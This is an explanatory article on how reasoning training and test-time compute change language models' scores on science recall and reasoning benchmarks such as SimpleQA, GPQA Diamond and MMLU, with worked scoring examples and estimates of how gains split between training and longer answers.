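# How reasoning training and test-time compute change AI performance on science recall and science reasoning

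## Recall items, reasoning items and how extra compute is added

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Until 2024, developers improved these models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, and other developers followed with systems such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose steeply, but it is less clear that recall and reasoning improved equally. Working on a problem for longer may make a model better at a physics derivation without making it more likely to remember which year a chemist was born. Anyone forecasting what models will do in a scientific field needs to know which of these two abilities is improving.

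A recall-heavy item is a test question that a model answers mainly by retrieving one stored fact. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) includes the question "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" Someone who has never come across the answer, Michio Sugeno, can't work it out by thinking hard.

A reasoning-heavy item still needs several steps of inference once the solver has the relevant facts. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) includes an example with invented units: if 4 daps equal 7 yaps, and 5 yaps equal 3 baps, how many daps equal 42 baps? The question supplies every fact, so the solver only has to convert 42 baps to 70 yaps, and 70 yaps to 40 daps.

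Most science questions require both recall and reasoning. Another item from Hendrycks and colleagues asks which damaged vessel explains a patient's low blood calcium after surgeons removed his thyroid and tied off several vessels in his neck. The solver has to know that the parathyroid glands regulate calcium, that they get their blood mostly from the inferior thyroid artery, and that this artery branches off the thyrocervical trunk. The solver then has to connect these facts, so a missing fact or a reasoning error can lead to a wrong answer.

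Models can also have a fact and fail to use it. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, correctly spelled out the acronym for the order of arithmetic operations, and then completed (1 + 1) × 2 with 3. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) had experts diagnose 120 wrong answers by GPT-4o, a much stronger OpenAI model, on a broad exam-style test. The experts attributed 39% of the errors to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to miscalculation. These figures are expert judgements about one model's errors. Reliably separating recall items from reasoning items takes other methods, such as giving a model the facts and checking whether it still fails.

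### Pre-training, reasoning training and test-time compute

In pre-training, a developer feeds the network a very large body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Facts that help with prediction end up encoded in the weights and are called the model's parametric knowledge. In a closed-book test, the model has no search, documents or tools, so it can draw only on this knowledge.

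Reasoning training comes after pre-training. The developer gives the model problems with checkable answers, often in mathematics or code. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the text of its working is called the reasoning trace. A program marks the final answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make the kind of working that led to correct answers more likely. Over many problems, the model learns habits such as splitting a problem into steps, checking a result and abandoning an approach that fails. The feedback on each attempt is little more than "right" or "wrong", so it is poorly suited to teaching new facts about chemistry, though it could well change how easily the model retrieves facts it already has. A released reasoning-trained model may also have learned new facts, because developers can change the pre-training text at the same time.

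Test-time compute is the computation a model spends while answering. In the usual case, and in all the cases that matter here, it leaves the weights alone. It comes in two basic forms:

- Sequential: the model writes a longer trace before it commits to an answer. The older version of this is chain-of-thought prompting, where the user simply asks for step-by-step working. Reasoning-trained models do it by default.
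- Parallel: the model produces many separate answers, and some rule picks among them. The rule may be a majority vote, or a second model (a verifier) that scores each candidate.

*A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) also covers self-correction, in which a model revises its own draft, and tree search, in which it explores several partial solutions and can back up from bad ones. The survey distinguishes between verifiers trained only on whether the final answer was correct and those trained on whether each step was correct. Verifiers trained on each step judge more precisely but need more human labelling.

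Developers provide different controls for sequential compute. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, needed three to cover 14 models. GPT-5 and related models take an effort setting such as low, medium or high. Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 take a thinking budget, a rough number of tokens to use. With the Qwen3 models and several small models derived from DeepSeek-R1, the experimenters appended the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, so that it would continue.

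### The general benchmarks

GPQA Diamond is the usual test of science reasoning. Its parent set, GPQA, has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled non-experts scored 34% on GPQA after spending over half an hour per question with web access, while people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field scored 65%. Diamond is the subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. A question can pass this filter because it requires a hard inference or because it requires an obscure fact, so Diamond is a mixed test that leans towards reasoning.

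MMLU, a benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues, has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Wang and colleagues consider most of it knowledge-driven. They built a harder version, MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions with up to ten options each. They removed every MMLU question that more than four of eight small models could answer and added problems that need longer derivations.

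SimpleQA, from Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, is a general trivia test of 4,326 short questions, each with a single indisputable answer. The paper's classifier put 858 of them, about a fifth, under science and technology. Even a question related to science may not test scientific knowledge; the Rosenblatt Award question, for example, is about who won a prize. Using SimpleQA as a proxy for recall of scientific facts, such as melting points or gene functions, therefore rests on an assumption, though a natural one. The grader marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the hallucination rate is the share of all questions that the model answers incorrectly.

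SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned set of 1,000 of those questions. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) removed wrong answer keys and near-duplicates (the original had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities). Their classifier labeled 3.7% of the remaining questions as needing reasoning and 7.3% as needing several steps, so the set is about as close to a pure recall test as public benchmarks get. Models with search tools score almost perfectly on it, so it is useful only for testing models without search.

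### Three comparisons, and what each leaves loose

The simplest comparison is between a reasoning-trained model and a different model without that training. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that o1-preview answered 42.7% of questions correctly and GPT-4o 38.2%, but among the smaller models, o1-mini scored slightly lower than GPT-4o-mini (8.1% and 8.6%). GPT-4o also declined to answer less often than o1-preview (1.0% and 9.2% of questions). Two models can differ in size, pre-training text and how the developer trained them to respond when uncertain, so a gap between their scores can reflect any of these differences as well as reasoning training.

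Comparing scores from different publishers adds another source of error. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, measured Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 55% on GPQA Diamond, averaged over 16 runs, while the model's developer reported 65%. Epoch AI attributed the difference to evaluation settings. This ten-point difference is as large as many of the gains that people credit to reasoning.

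A toggle comparison removes most of these problems by testing a model whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) use such models in *Thinking to Recall* because the weights, and therefore the stored facts, are identical in both conditions. They call the main factor that the toggle does not control ON/OFF bias. If a model saw more training examples with reasoning on than off, it may do better in that mode because of the extra practice, whatever the reasoning itself contributes. Both modes also belong to a model that has already had reasoning training, so the toggle measures the value of writing a reasoning trace but does not measure what the training did to the weights.

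Comparing effort settings also keeps the weights fixed, and it avoids ON/OFF bias because the mode stays the same. It measures the benefit of additional reasoning, which can be near zero even when going from no reasoning to some helps a lot. However, Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 often could not finish its reasoning at the lowest thinking budgets, so part of the improvement at higher budgets came from no longer being cut off. Changing the setting can also change how often a model declines to answer, so accuracy and hallucination rate have to be read together.

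### What "gains more" means

Suppose a change raises a model's score from 85% to 90% on a recall test and from 40% to 60% on a reasoning test. Which ability improved more?

| Scale | Recall, 85% to 90% | Reasoning, 40% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 5 | 20 |
| Rise relative to the old score | 6% | 50% |
| Log-odds | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Share of errors removed | one third | one third |

How much more reasoning improved than recall depends on the measure. Recall scores rose from 85% to 90% and reasoning scores from 40% to 60%, so reasoning gained four times as many percentage points. In log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a score $p$, which is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, recall rose from 1.73 to 2.20 and reasoning from −0.41 to 0.41, so reasoning gained not quite twice as much. The proportional drop in errors was the same for both, at one third, with errors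 per hundred questions falling from 15 to 10 on recall and from 60 to 40 on reasoning.

The right scale depends on the purpose. Percentage points show how many more questions the model now answers correctly. Error share is useful when each mistake has consequences. Log-odds are a common choice for comparing tests with different starting points, since they give more weight to gains near 100%, where points are hard to win. Dividing by the old score, as Gekhman and colleagues do in their summary measure, makes any gain from a low base look big. The same 5 points are a 6% rise from 85 and a 25% rise from 20.

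Faulty answer keys can reverse which test shows the larger gain. Suppose 5% of the questions on both tests have wrong keys, so that a perfect model would score 95%. A rise from 85% to 90% on the recall test is then half of the possible gain, while a rise from 40% to 60% on the reasoning test is just over a third, so recall improved more by this measure. Such errors are realistic for recall tests. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty, and Wang and colleagues found 350 wrong keys among the MMLU questions they reviewed. Guessing distorts low scores. A model that knows nothing scores about 25% on a four-option test, so if the reasoning scores came from such a test, the share of questions the model really solved rose from about 20% to 47%.

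Sometimes the choice of scale doesn't change which test gains more. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4o on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, once answering directly and once with step-by-step working. The working raised the MMLU score from 87.2% to 88.7% and the MMLU-Pro score from 53.5% to 72.6%. MMLU-Pro gained more in percentage points (19.1 against 1.5), in log-odds (0.83 against 0.14) and in the share of errors removed (41% against 12%). With Llama-3-8B, a small open model, the working lowered the MMLU score by 3.9 points and raised the MMLU-Pro score by 3.9. This is decent early evidence that writing out steps helps more where the questions need steps, but the comparison isn't clean because the tests also differ in the number of options and in how their makers chose the questions.

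The choice of questions also affects scores on SimpleQA Verified. To keep the test hard, Haas and colleagues preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong, and later dropped questions that all the leading models got right. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the original SimpleQA, while the reasoning-trained o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. Some of this difference is expected, because questions were chosen partly for GPT-4o's failures. Comparisons that use GPT-4o as the baseline on this set will probably favor the other model.

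Ceiling effects are now the bigger problem, and they are on the reasoning side. By 1 September 2026 the best score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard was 95.45%, or about nine misses in 198 questions, and the company has stopped running the test on new models. Epoch AI also calls GPQA "clearly saturated". New models can hardly gain on Diamond even if their reasoning has improved, whereas the best closed-book accuracy Haas and colleagues reported on SimpleQA Verified in 2025 was 55.3%. Comparing the newest models' gains on the two tests could thus make recall appear to catch up only because Diamond scores are already near the maximum. The informative comparisons are mostly from 2024 and 2025, when both tests had room for improvement.

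Diamond is also small. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page reports 65.2% for a single run of GPT-5.1 (standard error 3.4 points) and 71.7% for a single run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (standard error 3.2 points). If the runs are independent, the 6.5-point difference has a standard error of about 4.7 points, so it could easily be noise.

### Counting more than one attempt

All the scores so far are based on one answer per question. But a model's answers vary between samples, so a fact missing from one may appear in the next. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

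Say a model answers a question four times and is right once. Then pass@1 is 1/4. For pass@2, list the pairs one could draw from the four answers: there are six, and three of them include the right answer, so pass@2 is 1/2. And pass@4 is 1. With $n$ samples of which $c$ are correct, the general estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over all the questions in the test.

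Pass@k is useful for recall because it separates facts that are hard to retrieve from facts a model cannot produce at all. If the right answer turns up once in a hundred tries on average, pass@1 is 1% but pass@100 is about 63%. If the model never produces the answer, pass@k is zero for every k. Gekhman and colleagues sample up to 100 answers per question for this reason.

A high pass@k does not guarantee a useful answer, since somebody has to recognise the right one among the k attempts. Pass@k suits free-response tests like SimpleQA but is a poor measure of performance on multiple-choice tests like GPQA Diamond, because five random guesses at a four-option question include the right option 76% of the time.

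## Which science questions gained most when models were trained to reason

Physics exams usually require more calculation and less memorisation than biology exams. If reasoning training mostly helps models work through problems, physics scores should rise more than biology scores. In OpenAI's results for o1, scores rose most in physics, then chemistry, and only a little in biology, which fits that prediction. But the biology result is based on only 19 questions, and chemistry gained more than this explanation suggests.

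### Step-by-step prompting before o1

Part of this pattern had already appeared in models that wrote out their working only when asked. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. Writing out the steps added an average of 14.2 points on symbol-manipulation tasks, 12.3 points in mathematics (a category that included physics questions) and 6.9 points in logical reasoning. On all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

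Published results may overstate the benefits of a popular method, but Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tests. They tested 14 models on 20 datasets, prompting them once to answer immediately and once to reason step by step. Step-by-step reasoning raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, the two prompts gave nearly the same scores.

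MMLU and MMLU-Pro mix calculation with recall, so Sprague and colleagues looked for a way to predict which of their questions benefit from reasoning. The best predictor was whether the question or the model's working contained an equals sign, and a classifier trained on the full text did no better.

Sprague and colleagues report that questions with an equals sign account for as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU, but the share varied widely across the 14 models, from 10% to 100%, with a median of about 62%. For GPT-4o it was 58%. The claim is much closer to the results on MMLU-Pro, where the median was about 89% and GPT-4o's share was 97%.

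The two exams differ partly because only about a tenth of MMLU questions involve an equals sign, compared with roughly four in ten on MMLU-Pro. Dividing each group's contribution by its share of the questions gives the average gain per question, in percentage points:

| Model | MMLU, with "=" | MMLU, without | MMLU-Pro, with "=" | MMLU-Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23 | 2 | 39 | 1 |
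| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21 | 1 | 34 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17 | under 1 | 28 | under 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

On both exams, step-by-step working helped the three stronger models at least ten times as much on questions with an equals sign as on questions without one. Llama 2 7B, an older and much weaker model, gained about equally on both kinds of MMLU question. Writing out a calculation may help only once a model can do it fairly reliably.

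An equals sign indicates calculation, which is only one kind of reasoning. Questions that need several inferences but no arithmetic fall in the group without one, and prompting did little for them in 2024. Sprague and colleagues saw no overall improvement on MuSiQue, where the solver has to chain several facts together to reach a short answer. However, StrategyQA, whose questions also break down into steps, showed a consistent benefit in 10 of the 14 models.

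An experiment by Sprague and colleagues helps explain why calculation benefits so much more. Models first wrote the solution to a word problem as a short computer program, then either stated the answer at once or worked through the program line by line. Llama 3.1 70B scored 39.1% on GSM8K when it answered directly, 42.2% when it wrote a program and then answered at once, and 94.7% when it wrote a program and worked through it. So the model could usually set up the problem, but it often failed when it had to produce the result without writing down intermediate values. On a version of the test with larger numbers, it scored 47.8% when it worked through the program in writing, compared with 68.0% when a Python interpreter ran the program.

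This explanation applies to calculation in any subject. When Sprague and colleagues ranked MMLU-Pro subjects by the share of errors that step-by-step working removed, the top three for Llama 3.1 70B were mathematics, business and chemistry. Business ranked high because many of its questions are calculations about money. Accuracy in chemistry rose from 40.5% to 64.0%, almost exactly the same gain in percentage points as in mathematics. On the older MMLU, medical genetics ranked second on the same measure, with 57% of errors removed, but the number of correct answers rose only from 93 to 97 out of 100.

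### GPT-4o and o1 by subject

OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, gives separate scores for the three sciences in GPQA Diamond. The benchmark has 86 questions in physics, 93 in chemistry and 19 in biology (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*). The scores below are averages for a single answer, and the last three columns are calculated from them.

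| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points | Share of errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 | 82% | 2.17 |
| Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 | 41% | 1.00 |
| Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 | 20% | 0.34 |
| Diamond, all | 50.6% | 77.3% | 26.7 | 54% | 1.20 |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 90.8% | 2.8 | 23% | 0.30 |

The three sciences rank in the same order whether the gain is measured in points, share of errors eliminated or log-odds. The order changes only if the gain is divided by GPT-4o's score, which puts chemistry (61%) ahead of physics (56%) because GPT-4o started so low in chemistry. Correcting for lucky guesses cuts GPT-4o's chemistry score to about 20% and o1's to about 53%, but doesn't change the order in the table.

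Biology and MMLU are harder to rank. Biology scores rose more in points and slightly more in log-odds, but o1 removed a larger share of the errors on MMLU. Overall, o1 improved about as much on specialist biology questions, written so that their answers are hard to find by searching, as on MMLU, a broad exam that mostly tests knowledge.

With only 19 biology questions, each is worth 5.3 points, so the whole biology gain amounts to about one and a half questions. When OpenAI sampled 64 answers to each question and scored the most common one, o1 raised the biology total from 12 to 13 out of 19, and the earlier o1-preview got 14. This sample is too small to show that reasoning training fails to help in biology, since the results are consistent with a real gain of 20 points.

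The physics and chemistry samples are large enough to take more seriously. By majority vote, correct answers rose from 59 to 81 out of 86 in physics and from 40 to 61 out of 93 in chemistry. The gains were nearly equal in percentage points, at 26 and 23, but o1 eliminated a much larger share of the earlier errors in physics (81%) than in chemistry (40%).

Voting narrows the difference because it had already helped GPT-4o in physics. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score by 9.1 points in physics, 2.8 in chemistry and 1.6 in biology, so test-time compute helped most in physics even without reasoning training. This is likely because calculation errors lead to different wrong options, so the right answer can still be the most common, whereas a model that has learned something wrong about a reaction will tend to keep picking the same wrong option.

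Almost all of o1's overall gain of 26.7 points on Diamond came from physics (14.5 points) and chemistry (11.5 points). Biology contributed 0.7 points.

OpenAI also reported that o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but it charted only seven of them, so its announcement doesn't support a ranking of subjects by gain. o1 scored 4 points higher than o1-preview on Diamond but lower on MMLU overall (90.8% versus 92.3%), so the improvements between the two versions helped with hard science problems but not with the broad exam.

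OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum test-time compute, so the gains combine the effects of reasoning training and longer answers. GPT-4o and o1 may also have been pre-trained on different text, which could easily favour one science over another. However, such a difference is unlikely to have reproduced by chance the pattern that Sprague and colleagues found by changing only the prompt.

### Physics, chemistry and biology in Microsoft's tests

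Balachandran and colleagues, a team at Microsoft Research, ran nine models five times each on Diamond. The five reasoning-trained models, which included o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all scored over 25 points higher in physics than in chemistry and biology. The team suggests this may be because many physics problems need a series of fairly simple mathematical steps, while chemistry and biology depend more on knowledge or on steps specific to the field, such as breaking down a reaction.

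The conclusion that longer reasoning doesn't benefit all domains equally may well be right, but high physics scores don't establish it, because physics could have been ahead before reasoning training. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-4o already scored 19 points higher in physics than in chemistry, and o1 scored 28 points higher, so about two thirds of o1's lead over chemistry predates it. GPT-4o scored 2 points lower in physics than in biology, while o1 scored 24 points higher, so that entire lead appeared with o1. The comparison with biology is therefore the strongest evidence that reasoning training favoured physics, but it rests on only 19 biology questions.

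The reasoning-trained models also wrote their longest traces on chemistry problems and still did worse there than in physics. Balachandran and colleagues read this as a sign that the models were struggling to find a good solution. The pattern is consistent with the idea that more reasoning can't make up for a missing fact, but it is weak evidence, because models write longer traces and give more wrong answers on harder questions in any subject. A model could therefore benefit somewhat from the extra tokens and still score lower. Testing for that benefit would require running the same chemistry questions at several effort settings.

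If GPT-4o gets credit whenever any of five answers is right, it comes within 3.5 points of the best reasoning-trained model's average on Diamond. But that average was only 76–78%, and five blind guesses would score 76% by the same rule. GPT-4o's five tries did no better than guessing would have, so this result can't show that it found good lines of reasoning. Balachandran and colleagues nevertheless infer that a conventional model is very likely to produce a line of reasoning as good as the best reasoning model's, and that a better method of picking answers could recover most of the gain, which would seem to make reasoning training less important.

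Their tests without answer options are more informative. 3SAT is a logic puzzle in which the solver must find true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of conditions. The prompt contains everything needed, so recall hardly matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a conventional model, scored 12.9%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 81.3%, o1 88.9% and o3-mini 96.1%. These gaps are far larger than any on Diamond.

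Gains also varied among reasoning problems. On Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad problems, Balachandran and colleagues found larger improvements in algebra and number theory than in geometry and discrete mathematics. An independent test of o1-preview points to a related weakness in spatial reasoning. In *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, Davis (2024) gave the model 105 original school and college problems that he and Scott Aaronson had used on GPT-4 a year before. o1-preview still often failed problems that required spatial reasoning, but it did much better overall than GPT-4, even though GPT-4 had had the Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins. More reliable arithmetic is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for the improvement.

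Spatial reasoning could also account for some of chemistry's lag. Many organic chemistry questions depend on the shape of a molecule, and a model may recall every relevant reaction but still get wrong which group points where. We can't distinguish that kind of failure from a missing fact using Diamond scores alone, though the two would lead to very different forecasts. A model needs a source for a missing fact, whereas more reasoning training might improve how it handles structures.

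### What the answer options contribute

GPQA and MMLU are multiple-choice tests, so a model can pick the right answer without solving the problem as its author intended. If reasoning-trained models were only better at exploiting the answer options, their gains in each subject would overstate how well they can answer questions without options.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested this by removing the questions. They took 1,000 items from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test that covers 285 fields. Twelve models answered the full items and then saw only the options, with and without reasoning each time. The researchers switched reasoning off or set it to medium effort where the developer's interface allowed it. For the other models, they used a step-by-step prompt to elicit reasoning.

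Every model beat random guessing when it saw only the answer options. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing would give about 25%. But reasoning helped less here than on complete questions, significantly improving accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 when the model also saw the question. Raising GPT-5 Mini's effort setting from low to high made its reasoning traces longer but improved its options-only score only slightly.

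Some of the success at answering from the options alone came from clues unrelated to science. In one ARC question about which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle, which was wrong.

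That kind of trick wasn't the main way the models reached right answers. Balepur and colleagues classified 180 traces from ARC and found that the models more often recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or guessed what the question must have been. When a model tried to reconstruct the question, its reconstruction matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if it answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly. A trace may not record how a model reached its answer, but these traces passed three standard checks, including one in which the researchers planted clues among the options to see whether the models would mention them in the traces.

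Answer options inflate the scores of all these models more than they inflate the gains from reasoning. On SuperGPQA, several models without reasoning scored almost as well when given only the options as when given the full question, and turning reasoning on widened the gap between the two scores. If reasoning helped mainly by making models better at exploiting the options, that gap should have stayed about the same.

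Answer options could still favour physics in a subtler way. When the options are numbers, a model that calculates a value not on the list can detect the error and try again. A question about which enzyme cuts a particular protein doesn't offer this check. Balepur and colleagues didn't test Diamond, so the size of this effect there is unknown, but it would make the measured physics gain larger than it would be on the same problems without options.

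### Diamond near its ceiling

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026, scored 96% on GPQA Diamond, missing about eight questions. Scores this close to 100% distort comparisons between subjects as well as between models.

From o1 to GPT-6 Astra, two years later, chemistry scores rose more than physics scores, the reverse of the order in 2024. o1 already scored 92.8% in physics, so physics could rise by 7 points at most. GPT-6 Astra missed eight questions in total. Even if all eight were in chemistry, its chemistry score would be about 91%, some 27 points above o1's. This is weak evidence about which science benefits more from reasoning, since physics had little room left to improve.

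The rise in chemistry scores shows that the questions o1 missed in 2024 weren't permanently out of reach for language models. The improvement could come from better handling of chemical structures, more chemistry in the pre-training text, or exposure to the test itself, which has been public since 2023. Only the first would count as a gain in reasoning, and the overall scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

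A score of 96% on the whole test is almost no guide to a model's score in biology. The biology score could be anywhere from about 58%, if all eight misses were among the 19 biology questions, to 100%, if none were. The low end is below GPT-4o's biology score in 2024. Measuring how much reasoning training has improved performance in biology will require a test with far more biology questions, preferably not multiple choice.

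## How much of the gain comes from training and how much from longer answers

o1 differed from GPT-4o in two ways at once: OpenAI had given it reasoning training, and it wrote much longer answers. A developer pays for the training once, but someone has to pay for the longer answers every time the model gets a question. Estimates of training's share of the gain run from less than a tenth to about half. Much of that spread comes from how analysts define the split, because training is also what makes long answers useful.

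### How reasoning training changes a model

In reasoning training, the model attempts the same problem several times, and a program scores each final answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and attempts that score below it less likely.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used groups of eight attempts in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In GRPO, one of the most common algorithms, an attempt with mark $r_i$ gets the "advantage"

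$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of the eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm then makes every token of a right attempt more likely and every token of a wrong attempt less likely, in proportion to these scores.

Training reinforces every step in a successful attempt equally, so a pointless remark gets as much reinforcement as the step that solved the problem. Over thousands of problems, the effects on pointless remarks roughly cancel out, while habits that appear more often in correct attempts grow stronger.

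Say a quarter of a model's attempts include a check of the result, and those attempts succeed 40% of the time, compared with 30% for the rest. The average advantage is then +0.16 for attempts with a check and −0.05 for attempts without one. Training therefore makes checking more common, even though most attempts with a check failed. Backtracking also becomes more common if abandoning a bad approach raises the chance of a right answer.

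*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning, assuming that correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than incorrect reasoning does. The paper gives a similar explanation for why reasoning traces grow during training. A longer trace lets the model solve a problem in smaller steps, so long attempts succeed more often on average and training favours length. By the same argument, training also strengthens flawed habits that happen to produce right answers. A general preference for length may explain why reasoning-trained models write so much about easy problems.

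A model can have these habits before reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues give an example from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that had not had any. The problem was to find how many residents of a town own all four items on a list. The model first got −88/3, wrote that the number of residents can't be negative, and started again. Its second approach led to a contradiction, and its third gave the right answer, 73.

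GRPO is less suited to teaching missing facts, because the program that marks the attempts never shows the model the right answer. Suppose a problem requires the melting point of a compound that the model has never read about. If all eight attempts use wrong values and fail, they all get the same mark, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal version of this point: no algorithm in this family can make progress if the model can't generate any correct answers. A lucky guess would at best teach the model that one value. In pre-training, by contrast, a sentence that states the melting point gives the model direct feedback on the number.

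Developers can use reinforcement learning on factual questions to make stored facts easier for a model to retrieve. But the method is best suited to problems that the model already solves sometimes and that a program can easily grade. Epoch AI expects the largest gains on such tasks when the pre-training text also contains much of the relevant information. A physics problem with a numerical answer meets these conditions far better than a question that only a laboratory experiment can answer.

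### The gain in units of pre-training compute

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the value of reasoning training by asking how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It first fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's models as a function of their pre-training compute. It then found the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning-trained model's score, and divided this by the compute of the model without reasoning training. The result is the compute-equivalent gain:

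$$\text{CEG} = \frac{f^{-1}(\text{score of the reasoning-trained model})}{\text{compute of its counterpart}},$$

where $f$ is the fitted curve.

For o1 and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, the gain was about 9x. Epoch AI found gains of roughly 10x on MATH level 5 (high-school competition problems) and OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of a harder competition). Epoch AI thinks the reasoning-trained models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts, a small increase for gains of this size.

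The estimates are rough because Epoch AI had few models to fit a curve to and had to guess which ones belonged together. For example, it paired o3 with GPT-4o, but o3 may have been built on GPT-4.1. Anthropic was the only other developer with enough data, and the calculation for its models assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus some reasoning training. The gains for that pair ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of around 10x. Epoch AI also warns that the models may have seen test questions in training, and that ignoring other advances in pre-training could make the gain from reasoning look too small.

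The gain also varied between tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Reasoning-trained models hardly stood out on GeoBench, which asks where a photo was taken, or on a creative writing test.

Epoch AI suggests that tasks like these are harder for developers to train for, because a program can't easily judge a story, and that weak image understanding may limit scores on GeoBench. Recognising a place is also closer to recall than to calculation, so the GeoBench result fits the idea that reasoning adds little to recall. The evidence is weak, though, because GeoBench differs from a maths exam in several ways.

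A compute-equivalent gain depends on how much extra pre-training compute raises scores on the test. Suppose ten times as much pre-training compute adds 20 points on one test and 10 points on another. If reasoning training adds 10 points to both, its compute-equivalent gain is about 3x on the first test and 10x on the second. Epoch AI's main estimates all come from mathematics and GPQA Diamond, so we shouldn't assume that reasoning gives a 10x compute-equivalent gain on a recall test like SimpleQA.

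### Splitting the gain between training and length

Users can switch off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode, so Epoch AI could estimate the effects of training and test-time compute separately. It attributed the improvement from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off to training, and the further improvement with thinking on to test-time compute. The two contributed about equally. Since these gains multiply, an even split of a 10x gain would be about 3.2x for each.

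But even with extended thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, by Epoch AI's count. Some of the gain Epoch AI credited to training therefore came from longer answers.

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord used the same data to correct for this. He plotted 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote and found they lay close to a straight line. He extended the line down to the number of tokens that 3.5 Sonnet used. The gap between the line and 3.5 Sonnet's actual score is his estimate of what training adds at a fixed answer length. He attributes the rest of the rise, up to 3.7 Sonnet's best score, to longer answers.

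| Test | Training at fixed length (points) | Longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The 28-point gain on MATH level 5 required answers up to 30 times as long, which cost about 30 times as much per question. The 15-point gain on GPQA Diamond took more than ten times the compute. On MATH, each doubling of answer length added nearly 6 points, about as much as training added at a fixed length.

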